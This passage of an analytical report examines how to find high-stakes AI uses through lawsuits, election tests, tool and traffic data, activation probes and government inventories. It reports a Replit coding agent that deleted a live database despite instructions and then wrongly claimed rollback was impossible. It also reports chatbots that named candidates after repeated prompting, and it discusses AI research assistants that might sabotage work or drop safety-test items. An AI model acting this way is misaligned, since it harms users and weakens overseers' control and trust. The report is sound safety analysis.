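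The sector is still useful for deciding which deployments to look at first. An agency that pays benefits has more ways to ruin someone than a company that recommends films, so a researcher with no other information should start with the agency. Knowing the sector also helps the researcher decide which protection to check first: in a clinic, whether a professional sees the output before the patient acts on it; on a grid, how far a fault could spread before an automatic system isolates it; and in a welfare office, whether a claimant can stop a decision before losing benefits.

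Even this fails when a use belongs to two sectors. Medicare's payment trial, for example, is healthcare to the patient and a public service to the government. A researcher who filed it under healthcare might check only whether clinicians review refusals, and miss important questions about appeals and what the companies stand to gain, which would be more obvious if the trial were filed under public services.

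A low-stakes use may not stay low-stakes, as Relins and Birks would point out. A welfare office could take the software that sorts consultation responses and use it to sort complaints from people whose benefits have stopped. The software and its error rate might be the same, but a misplaced complaint could now leave a family without money for months. An assessment of the original use would not cover the new one, even though both belong to public services.

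## Serious harm from uses that no list names

Some uses of AI belong to no single sector, and lawmakers have deliberately left others off their lists. The same general chatbot answers questions about medicine, voting and homework. A coding agent, which writes and runs software for users, may work for both a florist and a bank. AI companies use their models to help build new ones, and armed forces use AI to find targets. Someone who searched only the official lists would miss most of the serious harm these uses can do.

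### What eight states allege against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed in their own state courts but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful. They allege that the chatbot has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Florida brought a similar suit in June, and private plaintiffs have filed many more.

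The states are suing OpenAI under consumer-protection law, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). So their case doesn't depend on whether any regulator has classed ChatGPT as high-risk. The European list of high-risk uses would not have helped them much, because it doesn't name talking with a distressed teenager.

OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Levy reports that, by the company's figures, teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average could hide very heavy use by a few. If 19 teenagers spend two minutes a day and one spends four hours, the average is about 14 minutes.

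The allegations are unproven, and complaints tend to feature the worst conversations, so they can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT harms people. They are more useful for judging how severe the harm could be, and the worst harm alleged is death. The only person in the conversation is the user, who may be in no state to notice that the advice is bad.

### Wrong answers about how to vote

A less dramatic harm came up before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe the nonprofit's commissioned test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI search. The researchers asked common questions, worded exactly as in Google's autocomplete suggestions, and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

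In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong. Some errors were harmless, but 5.9% of the answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Error rates depended more on the service than on the question. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

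NPR ran a smaller test of whether chatbots would tell people whom to vote for, the subject of McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. All five chatbots declined at first. After two or three prompts, often including the excuse of being in a hurry, four of them gave lists of candidates to a liberal and a conservative persona, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting.

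The companies disputed parts of this. OpenAI said that NPR's experiment was designed to provoke a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the nonprofit did part of its research through a developer interface. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with Claude's answers on the web and found them similar. Anthropic also said that only about 0.01% of American Claude conversations in one September week included a question about whom or what to vote for. That figure addresses the concern about recommendations better than the one about deadlines, since it would not include questions about when to register.

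Giving a voter the wrong deadline does much less harm than giving a patient the wrong insulin dose, but the voter can't recover a lost vote after the polls close. A chatbot may also repeat the same wrong date to everyone in the district who asks. The European list includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but a chatbot that gets a date wrong has no such purpose.

In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion, argues in the piece that people should compare chatbots with existing search tools, which were never perfectly useful or neutral either. That comparison is essential for deciding whether voters should avoid chatbots. It matters less to a researcher looking for dangerous failures, because a voter who trusts a wrong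 election date stays at home whether or not a search engine would have misled them too.

### Rare harms across a billion users

OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At that scale, a harm caused by very few conversations can still affect many people. Adding up a harm across everyone a system serves is called aggregation.

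Suicide risk is one example. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For a chatbot with a billion weekly users, the same share would be 1.5 million people a week. Suppose, using invented rates, that the chatbot answers 1 in 1,000 of them badly and that 1 in 100 of those who get a bad answer die because of it. That would be 1,500 bad answers and 15 deaths a week, or 780 deaths a year.

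The people in crisis bear the entire risk of death, which is 1 in 100,000 in each week that they turn to the chatbot. Averaged over all users, the risk would be about 1 in 1.3 million a year. Under the British nuclear limits that Koessler and colleagues cite, a yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, so a regulator who looked only at this misleading average might see no reason to act.

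Better models reduce the total, but not to a small number. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. The same percentage reduction in the example's deaths would leave about 160 to 270 a year, roughly as many people as a large airliner carries.

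The result depends heavily on the invented rates. If bad answers were ten times rarer, the estimate would fall from 780 deaths a year to 78. The example also leaves out anyone the chatbot saves by persuading them to call a friend or a doctor. If it saves more than 780 people a year this way, it saves lives on balance, and that would be a good reason to keep it running. The 780 deaths would still deserve investigation, as a fatal overdose would at a hospital that saves thousands of patients.

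Adding up small harms across many people would also make every popular product high-stakes. If a film recommender wastes ten minutes for each of 100 million viewers, it wastes about 1,900 years in total, yet nobody loses more than ten minutes. A simple way to avoid this is to multiply the harm by the number of people affected only when it is serious for each of them.

As an exception, small harms should count when together they cause a serious one. No single voter loses much when a vote goes missing, but 3,000 missing votes can decide who governs a state. Wasted minutes normally don't add up to a serious harm, because one viewer's boredom doesn't affect anyone else's.

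### A coding agent and a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit apologised and said it would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

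Lemkin was building a web application, an ordinary task that no list of high-stakes uses would include. The agent needed only write access to the live database to do damage. Lemkin's instruction did not remove that access, and an instruction alone gives no protection if the agent ignores it.

The same mistaken command can be trivial or disastrous depending on what the agent can reach.

| What the agent can delete | What the mistake does | How people recover |
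|---|---|---|
| A practice copy | Interrupts the work | They make another copy |
| A live database, but not its backups | Stops the service and may lose recent entries | They restore a backup |
| A live database and its backups | Destroys the records | They rebuild what they can by hand |
| A hospital's medication records and their backups | Leaves staff without patients' doses and allergies | They rebuild the records, but some patients may already have come to harm |

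Lemkin's case ended up close to the second row, although for a while he believed it matched the third. In the last row, a failure involving the same model and the same command could kill someone.

The stakes of a general-purpose agent therefore depend on the particular installation rather than the product, and they can change when a user connects another account. Data on the tools agents call can still show which kinds of access are common. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to consider every action that an affordance could enable, including those the task doesn't need. For Lemkin's agent, that would have meant asking whether it could delete data before connecting it to the live database. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access, in which case a review at installation would not be enough.

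Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in the second Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. They list least privilege first among their ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Restricting an agent makes it less useful, however. An agent that can't change the live system can't repair it overnight, and a company that loses money every minute its website is down may reasonably accept higher stakes for a faster repair. The company can still keep its backups out of the agent's reach with very little downside.

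The state lawsuits also concern agents that act against their users' intentions. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Iowa's complaint has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Testing an agent that can reach the outside world may expose other people to harm before the company has released any product.

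### AI that helps to build AI

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

Stix and colleagues count AI research and development as a high-stakes context, but none of the eight areas on the European list covers it. The argument for calling it high-stakes depends on what happens to the models the research produces, since an experiment on a company's servers doesn't directly injure anyone. That argument needs four premises.

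The first premise, that AI now does enough of this work for its mistakes to matter, looks secure. The estimate may be too high, since Anthropic's models were rating their own contribution, and "led" may not mean much if a person chose the question and approved the result. But even half the estimate would be 13%, many times the February figure. Anthropic is also not alone, as Bengio and colleagues state that AI developers now use AI internally to automate major parts of safety and oversight.

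The next premise is that a mistake in the work can pass into a later model. Suppose an AI assistant prepares a safety test of 1,000 questions and drops 40 of them because they crash the program. If those 40 are the ones that would have drawn out dangerous advice, the new model gets a perfect score and the developers release it with the fault. Most research mistakes don't affect a later model, since a mislabelled chart or a failed experiment usually just wastes an afternoon. The premise therefore applies only to work that shapes or checks the model, such as selecting training data and writing safety tests.

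The argument also assumes that people may not catch the mistake before release. Bengio and colleagues warn that when developers use AI to oversee AI, human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. However, research is loosely coupled in Perrow's sense, because people can take time to recheck code and test results. AI reviewers also find errors that people overlook.

This is a serious objection, but the extra time helps only if someone uses it, and a company racing its competitors may not. A reviewer built on the same model may also have the flaw that caused the error, and so miss it. Deliberate sabotage by an AI research assistant would be harder to find than an accidental error, and researchers have begun to test for it.

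Finally, once the model is in use, the flaw has to do severe harm that is difficult to undo. A developer could withdraw a faulty model from its own servers and bring back the old one within a day, but only after somebody has noticed the fault. It can't recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep the files. Bengio and colleagues describe the spread of risk from such models as irreversible.

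Another objection to this last premise is that it counts the same harm twice. If a flawed model proposes a fatal dose, the death is already counted in the stakes of the hospital's dosing system. An estimate of the total harm from AI should count that death only once. But a researcher deciding where to look has good reason to consider both the hospital and the laboratory, because one better safety test in the laboratory could protect every hospital that uses the model.

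Together, the premises support calling some laboratory work high-stakes, but not all of the 26%. The category includes assistants that draft safety tests or control access to a model's weights, but not those that tidy charts. The premise most open to doubt is that people would miss the mistake. Researchers can test it by planting errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Maven and the school in Minab

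Military use differs from the other cases because lawmakers deliberately left it out. The American memorandum on federal agencies excludes national security systems, much as the EU AI Act excludes military ones.

Maven, a system that Palantir supplies to the American military, combines imagery and other intelligence to help staff identify and choose targets. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

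The cause is disputed. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

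These accounts may be compatible. The software could have displayed an old record exactly as designed, and people could have trusted the record because it appeared in a modern system beside a thousand good ones. Investigators who looked only for software faults would then clear Maven, even though the system would have helped cause the deaths.

The pace of the strikes suggests but does not prove that there was too little time for careful review. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes for each target, and staff may have prepared many of the targets before the war began. Early preparation is also risky, because a building recorded as a barracks may have become a school by the time it is struck.

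A researcher can judge the stakes before any of this is settled. A strike on the wrong target can kill many people at once, nobody can reverse it, and the people in the building have no chance to object. This would be true even if the final report found that AI had nothing to do with Minab. The findings matter more for choosing what to test, because a failure caused by old data calls for a different study than one caused by ignored warnings or excessive trust in software.

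### When too many things are high-stakes

A critic could say that if "high-stakes" covers things as different as chatbots, coding agents, AI laboratories and armies, the term no longer helps a researcher with money for two studies decide which to run.

This objection has a history in work on concepts of harm. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual spread of such concepts, downward to milder cases and outward to new kinds of case. In the 1970s "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child. It now also covers office workers shunning a colleague. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that "safety" has spread in both directions. Engineers traditionally used it for unacceptable risks to health, property and the environment. In AI it now extends down to users' moods and out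 to social injustice and human extinction.

Fearnley and Habli warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the concept "operationally meaningless". They also quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination at work. "High-stakes" could lose its meaning in the same way. Including a chatbot's effect on its users' moods would extend the term to less serious harms, and including elections and AI research extends it to other kinds of use.

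Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether the expansion is progress overall, but it also has benefits. It draws attention to harms that people used to overlook and pushes anyone who writes a safety case to specify which harms they mean. A researcher who applied the label only to hospitals and power grids would have a tidy category, but it would exclude the conversations in the state lawsuits.

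Attaching the label to actions and permissions instead of whole products is a better way to keep it selective. Labelling all of ChatGPT high-stakes covers a billion people, most of whom want help with routine tasks such as writing an email, whereas labelling only its replies to people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning covers about 0.15% of them in a given week. The same approach would include permission to delete live data, changes to a safety test and nominating a target, but exclude fixing a web page's layout, tidying a chart and scheduling truck repairs.

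This works best when the action is easy to recognise. Software can block a delete command until a person approves it, and an auditor can count how often that happens. Conversations are harder, because a chatbot needs no special permission to give advice and people in distress do not always say that they are. Some harms also have no single identifiable moment. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for four hours every night may come to depend on it without ever receiving a reply that a reviewer would flag, so a study of that harm would have to follow users for months instead of only grading individual messages.

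## Measuring where AI is already used at high stakes

Researchers who apply the high-stakes label to actions and permissions need to know which actions AI systems already take and where, but nobody keeps a complete record. A model's provider sees its own customers' traffic, a government knows some of what its agencies run, and developers publish some of the tools they build. This leaves four main kinds of evidence, which differ in what is counted and in the test used for high stakes.

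| Evidence | What it counts | What makes an item high-stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools | Tools that developers share for AI agents | Workers in the matching occupation rate the impact of their decisions above 75 out of 100 |
| Provider traffic | Single actions by agents | An AI model gives the action a high score from 1 to 10 |
| Text classifiers | Conversations and other texts | The wording suggests that serious harm could follow |
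| Public records | Government uses and reported incidents | An official applies a legal definition, or a curator judges the harm |

### Tools that developers publish for agents

An agent needs a tool to do anything outside its own conversation, so the available tools give an early idea of what agents can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Developers package the tools in "servers", small programs that usually each connect to one service. A calendar server might have one tool that reads appointments and another that deletes them.

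Stein sorted the tools into three kinds with the help of a language model. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file, a bank balance or a drone's course. Human validators agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

Stein estimated from monthly downloads that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

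More action does not necessarily mean higher stakes, since adding a calendar appointment is also an action. To measure stakes, Stein used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which includes workers' survey answers about how their decisions usually affect other people, or their employer's reputation or finances. Each occupation has a score from 0 to 100 based on these answers. Stein counts scores below 50 as low-stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high. Stein used a language model to match each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks, then gave the tool the score of the occupation that does that task.

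By this measure, most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance is the main exception, because its high-stakes occupations have more action tools than the overall pattern predicts. Stein also found high-stakes servers for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and drafting legal documents. An occupation's score barely predicts how many action tools it has, explaining only about 3% of the variation across occupations with tools.

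The number of servers that can handle payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payments roughly kept pace with overall growth. The increase still matters for stakes because agents that can make payments can lose money. Stein found a trend towards tools that pay directly in cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer is harder to reverse.

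### Whether an occupation's rating fits a tool

The O\*NET score is useful because it comes from people who do the work, not from an AI company or its model, and because it puts accountants and systems administrators on the same scale. Another researcher can also repeat the exercise next year and compare the results.

But a worker makes many kinds of decisions, while a tool usually does one small part of the job. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations typically support their less serious tasks. Medical tools, for instance, process images but do not authorise prescriptions, so giving them a doctor's score overstates their stakes.

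The score can also be too low. Stein's examples of widely used tools include a server that grades students in bulk, which counts as low-stakes, and one that sends emails and manages permissions in an online workspace, which counts as high-stakes. But a wrong grade can make a student lose a university place, and a bulk tool can repeat the mistake for a whole year group, while most emails do little harm. Systems administration scores in the middle, even though a systems administrator's tools can delete a hospital's medication records.

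Part of the problem is that the survey question asks what *usually* follows from a worker's decisions. A job that involves a thousand trivial decisions and a single decision that could kill someone may therefore score misleadingly low. The question also combines harm to other people with damage to the employer's image, and it does not ask whether the harm is reversible.

The method is least useful for general-purpose tools. A browser tool can order a pizza or empty a savings account, but the method gives it a single rating. Servers with such tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads involved tools that can take actions. So for about half of measured use, a tool's assigned occupation is a poor guide to what the agent is doing.

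An occupation's rating is good enough for deciding which groups of tools to examine first. Researchers can better judge a particular tool by asking what it can change, who would suffer from a mistake and whether they could reverse it. An accountant's agent might have one tool that displays an invoice and another that pays it. The occupation is the same for both, but only the second can send money to the wrong person.

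### Downloads and private tools

Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. A hospital that installs a tool once and runs it a million times may count as one download, while a developer who sets up a new test machine every day counts as 365 a year. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download data. On one of the two download sites, 13 servers accounted for 79% of all downloads, so misclassifying one popular server could noticeably change the totals.

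Tools that organisations build for themselves do not appear, so Stein describes the results as a lower bound. The gap is probably largest for the highest-stakes uses. A bank, for example, has little to gain from publishing the code that connects an agent to its payment system, and has good security reasons to keep it private.

Published tools are useful mainly because they appear early. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, Anthropic added its own calendar tools in April 2025, and OpenAI added its own in August. A researcher who noticed a similar server for insulin pumps might have several months to study it before many patients depended on one.

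### A million tool calls

An AI provider's traffic shows what agents do with their tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's customer traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message.

Anthropic's model Claude gave each call a risk score from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). This score is closer to a measure of stakes than of risk. Claude used its general judgement instead of fixed criteria, so Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions. It published averages for groups of similar calls.

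| Group of calls | Average risk score |
|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal access keys | 6.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 |

The cryptocurrency score is close to the one for meeting reminders, whereas Stein's method puts a server for financial trading in its highest class. Both ratings could be reasonable, because a trade may involve ten dollars or ten million, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades in its sample were real or simulated.

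Most of the calls were low-risk. Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible and 73% as having a human involved in some way. These figures are less reassuring about the worst calls than about the average one.

Whether an action can be reversed does not determine how serious it is. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which need not be serious. Retrieving a medical record changes nothing in the database, so it would presumably count as reversible. But if the agent retrieves the wrong patient's record and a doctor prescribes from it, the person who takes the drug may die.

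The 73% is an upper bound on human involvement. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported a human where there was none. This can happen when an agent processes a message that a person wrote, but no person is directing the agent. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for very simple ones (87%).

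A researcher would most like to know how many calls were both irreversible and unsupervised, but that number can't be calculated from the two percentages alone. If the two features were unrelated, about 0.2% of the calls, or some 2,200 in the sample, would have both. But people may supervise irreversible actions more closely, in which case the number could be near zero. If they supervise them less, it could be as high as 8,000.

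### Why counting calls hides rare, grave uses

Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work that takes many steps. Suppose a hospital's coding agent makes 500 calls per job, while its dosing agent orders each dose with one. If the hospital runs 100 coding jobs and orders 100 doses in a day, the doses account for only 0.2% of the calls. A random sample of calls would consist almost entirely of edits to code, even though any one of the doses could kill a patient.

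Averaging also hides serious calls. A group with 990 calls that score 1 and ten that score 10 has an average of 1.09, which would rank it below meeting reminders in the table above.

A sample of this size has about a 37% chance of missing a use that makes up one call in a million. A larger sample would help, but Anthropic also leaves out groups with too few calls or too few customers. So if only one hospital uses Claude to adjust ventilators, that use will not appear in the published results, even if the hospital makes thousands of calls a day.

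The minimum is justified because a group with one customer might reveal who that customer is. Anthropic could reduce the problem by sampling customers first and then examining the highest-scoring calls from each. With 10,000 customers and ten calls from each, it would have only 100,000 calls to examine, and a hospital's few dose orders would no longer be sampled from the same pool as another company's millions of code edits. It could then publish the results under broad headings such as "changes to medical treatment".

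The opposite problem occurs at the top of the risk scale, where several groups appear to be security tests in which someone asks an agent to steal keys to see whether it will. Counting these as real uses would overstate how often agents do dangerous work. Anthropic's data also cover only its own models, and customers may have people checking the output in ways Anthropic cannot observe.

### Probes that flag high-stakes conversations

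A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice without ever calling a tool, so the text of the conversation may be the only evidence. Running a large language model on every conversation would be expensive for a service with a billion users, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers called probes on activations from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent each word or part of a word as it processes a text. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and combines the results into one score. Because the model has already computed the activations, a probe needs about a million times less computing than a separate language model that does the same job.

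GPT-4o generated the training data, starting with pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations. In one pair, the high-stakes situation is a teacher and her students discovering that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and the low-stakes one is another class losing interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people in each situation might send.

GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10 and gave its confidence in that rating. The researchers kept messages that scored 1–3 as low-stakes and 8–10 as high-stakes. They discarded messages that scored 4–7 and any with low-confidence ratings, which left about 8,000 for training.

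The researchers tested the probes on six existing collections of text, including doctors' reports, conversations between doctors and patients, and social media posts about mental health. GPT-4o labelled the texts in the same way, and they again removed the ambiguous cases. They then balanced each collection so that half of its texts were high-stakes.

The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. This means that, on average, they gave a randomly chosen high-stakes text a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes text more than 91% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

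A monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. When McKenzie and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of low-stakes texts caused false alarms, the best probe caught about 43% of the high-stakes texts. The best language model, which takes much more compute to run, caught about 55%.

False alarms become a bigger problem in ordinary traffic, where far fewer than half of conversations are high-stakes. If 1,000 out of a million conversations were high-stakes, the probe at the same threshold would correctly flag 430 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so about one alarm in 24 would be right.

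This may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the conversation to a better classifier. The researchers recommend using probes as such a first filter, with a lower threshold that catches more high-stakes cases but also raises more false alarms. They found that combining a probe with a language model often worked better than using either alone.

It is a more serious problem for anyone trying to *count* high-stakes conversations. In the example, someone who knew both error rates exactly could subtract the false alarms and recover the true figure of 1 in 1,000. But if the false-alarm rate in this traffic were actually 1.1%, the same calculation, still assuming 1%, would give more than 3 in 1,000.

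### What the discarded cases contained

Removing ambiguous examples makes sense when training a classifier, because unclear labels make the main pattern harder to learn. It is harder to justify when testing how well the classifier will work, because people need help with the cases that scored 4–7, where the answer depends on how "high-stakes" is defined. They need little help telling a suicidal message from a question about where to have dinner.

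Leaving borderline cases out of a test can make a classifier look much better than it is. Suppose a third of real conversations are clearly high-stakes, a third are clearly low-stakes and a third are in between. If a classifier is right about 90% of the time on the clear cases and 50% of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is about 77%, but its accuracy on a test without the middle third would be about 90%.

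People disagreed about many of the remaining cases too. When the researchers themselves rated samples from the test collections, two raters agreed on whether a text was high-stakes only about 78% of the time. They agreed with GPT-4o about 87% of the time, which is some evidence that its labels are sensible. In a collection of prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, where cultural background often mattered, the raters agreed with each other only 58% of the time.

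A probe can also react to particular words more than to the situation described. The word "emergency" led the probe to flag a question about whether it was wrong to go out through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery. A prompt advocating "responsible money laundering" could escape detection because it sounded ethical.

The text may contain none of the information that matters. In the American insulin case, a probe might have flagged the typed summary because it was medical, but it could not have detected that a nurse would copy the dose without checking it. Probes are probably better at finding conversations about dangerous subjects than at finding dangerous uses of harmless-looking text.

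A hospital could improve on the general version by labelling its own examples. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 examples from the intended setting made a probe more accurate. If the hospital kept the ambiguous cases and had two clinicians explain their ratings, it would also learn where its staff disagree about what counts as high-stakes.

### Government inventories

Government records name actual deployments, which the other sources usually cannot do. The latest American inventory lists 3,611 AI uses at 56 federal agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact, a legal category that depends on whether AI is a principal basis for a significant decision. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these, including a tool that summarises clinical data.

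Searching the data for the words "high-impact" would overstate the count by a quarter, because it would also return 110 uses labeled "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact" (AI Analytics, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, 2026). Each of these uses was presumed high-impact under the rules, but the agency decided it was not.

Those 110 may be the most interesting entries in the inventory for a researcher. Many agencies justified the exclusion by saying that AI was not the principal basis for a decision, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Some of them are surely right, but these uses are worth checking because an official who relies on a model's score without admitting it would give the same explanation.

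Agencies also have an incentive to avoid the high-impact label. In April 2026 they had to apply minimum safety practices to certain high-impact uses or stop those uses. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around that time, in some cases by removing the label. An agency might have removed it to correct a mistake, because it had restricted what the tool does, or to avoid the safety work. The final count would be the same in each case.

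Agencies also differ in how they classify their uses. The Department of Health and Human Services reported 447 uses, the most of any agency, but labelled very few of them high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification of that agency's high-impact uses. A month earlier, the federal personnel office had advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If agencies follow that advice, the high-impact count could stay low even as more of them use AI in hiring.

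Growth in the inventory is just as hard to interpret. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 in a year, mainly because it began reporting research projects it had previously left out. The overall growth rate is also uncertain. Government Executive reports 105% and FedScoop nearly 70%, because they start from different totals for 2024. The 3,611 uses in the inventory also include pilots, plans and retired projects as well as systems in operation.

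OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use common commercial AI products without listing each use in their inventories, unless they judge a use to be high-impact. A White House budget official said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. If one of those employees uses it to draft refusals of disability benefits and nobody recognises that use as high-impact, it may not appear in the inventory.

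The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory, so it omits military health care as well as weapons and spying. The Defense Health Agency runs hospitals and clinics for the American military, where a wrong dose can be as deadly as in civilian care. Its first annual report on AI describes more than 400 projects, from clinical care to administration (Dille, 2026, *Defense Health Agency reports widespread AI adoption*). That is nearly as many as the Department of Health and Human Services has in the whole inventory.

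Britain asks its central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals directly with the public. This test, like Europe's "materially influence", is probably broader than the American "principal basis". The records describe how each tool works and what people do with its output, which helps a researcher judge controllability. But departments had published only 33 records by January 2025, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, so the lack of a record is very weak evidence that a department is not using AI.

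### Incident databases

Two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, record cases in which AI has caused harm or controversy, and both rely heavily on news reports. An incident is better evidence than a high score from a model because it shows that a failure has happened and often how people responded.

The databases are much less useful for identifying the most dangerous deployments. Suppose one contains 20 incidents involving a chatbot with a billion users and two involving a diagnostic tool that doctors have used on 1,000 patients. The diagnostic tool has 100,000 times as many incidents per person, despite having fewer in total. The databases seldom include the number of users, so ranking deployments by incident count tends to put the most popular products first.

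Journalists also hear about some failures far more often than others. Lemkin's deleted database became news because he publicly described what had happened. A hospital that made the same mistake might tell only its patients, its insurer and a regulator. A nurse who catches a wrong dose before giving it has nothing newsworthy to report, although her near miss might be the best available warning of a later death.

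Severity ratings add another source of error. Vei and colleagues cite evidence that curators often disagree about severity, and attribute the disagreement partly to incomplete information about what happened. They analyzed annotated incidents and identified political and physical harms as the most urgent. They may be right, but the press also pays unusual attention to politics and physical injuries, so these harms are more likely to enter a database.

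Incident records are weakest for rare disasters, because a system that could cause one will probably have no entry until it does.

### Finding a deployment that each source would miss

Suppose a government hospital uses an AI agent to summarise patients' records before appointments. A doctor reads every summary. The software that connects the agent to the records also lets it change a patient's list of medicines. Busy staff have started asking the agent to "tidy up" lists that contain duplicates. One day it removes a blood thinner that looks like a duplicate but is not.

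| Source | What it could show | Why it would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Government inventory | The hospital uses AI to summarise records | Summarising sounds harmless, and the entry does not mention changes to the list |
| Published tools | The connecting software can change lists of medicines | Nobody can tell which hospitals use that function |
| Provider traffic | An agent makes a few such changes a day | There are too few to appear in published results |
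| Text classifier | Staff ask the agent to tidy up lists | The requests sound routine and get low scores |
| Incident database | Agents have deleted important data elsewhere | None of the cases involves medicines |

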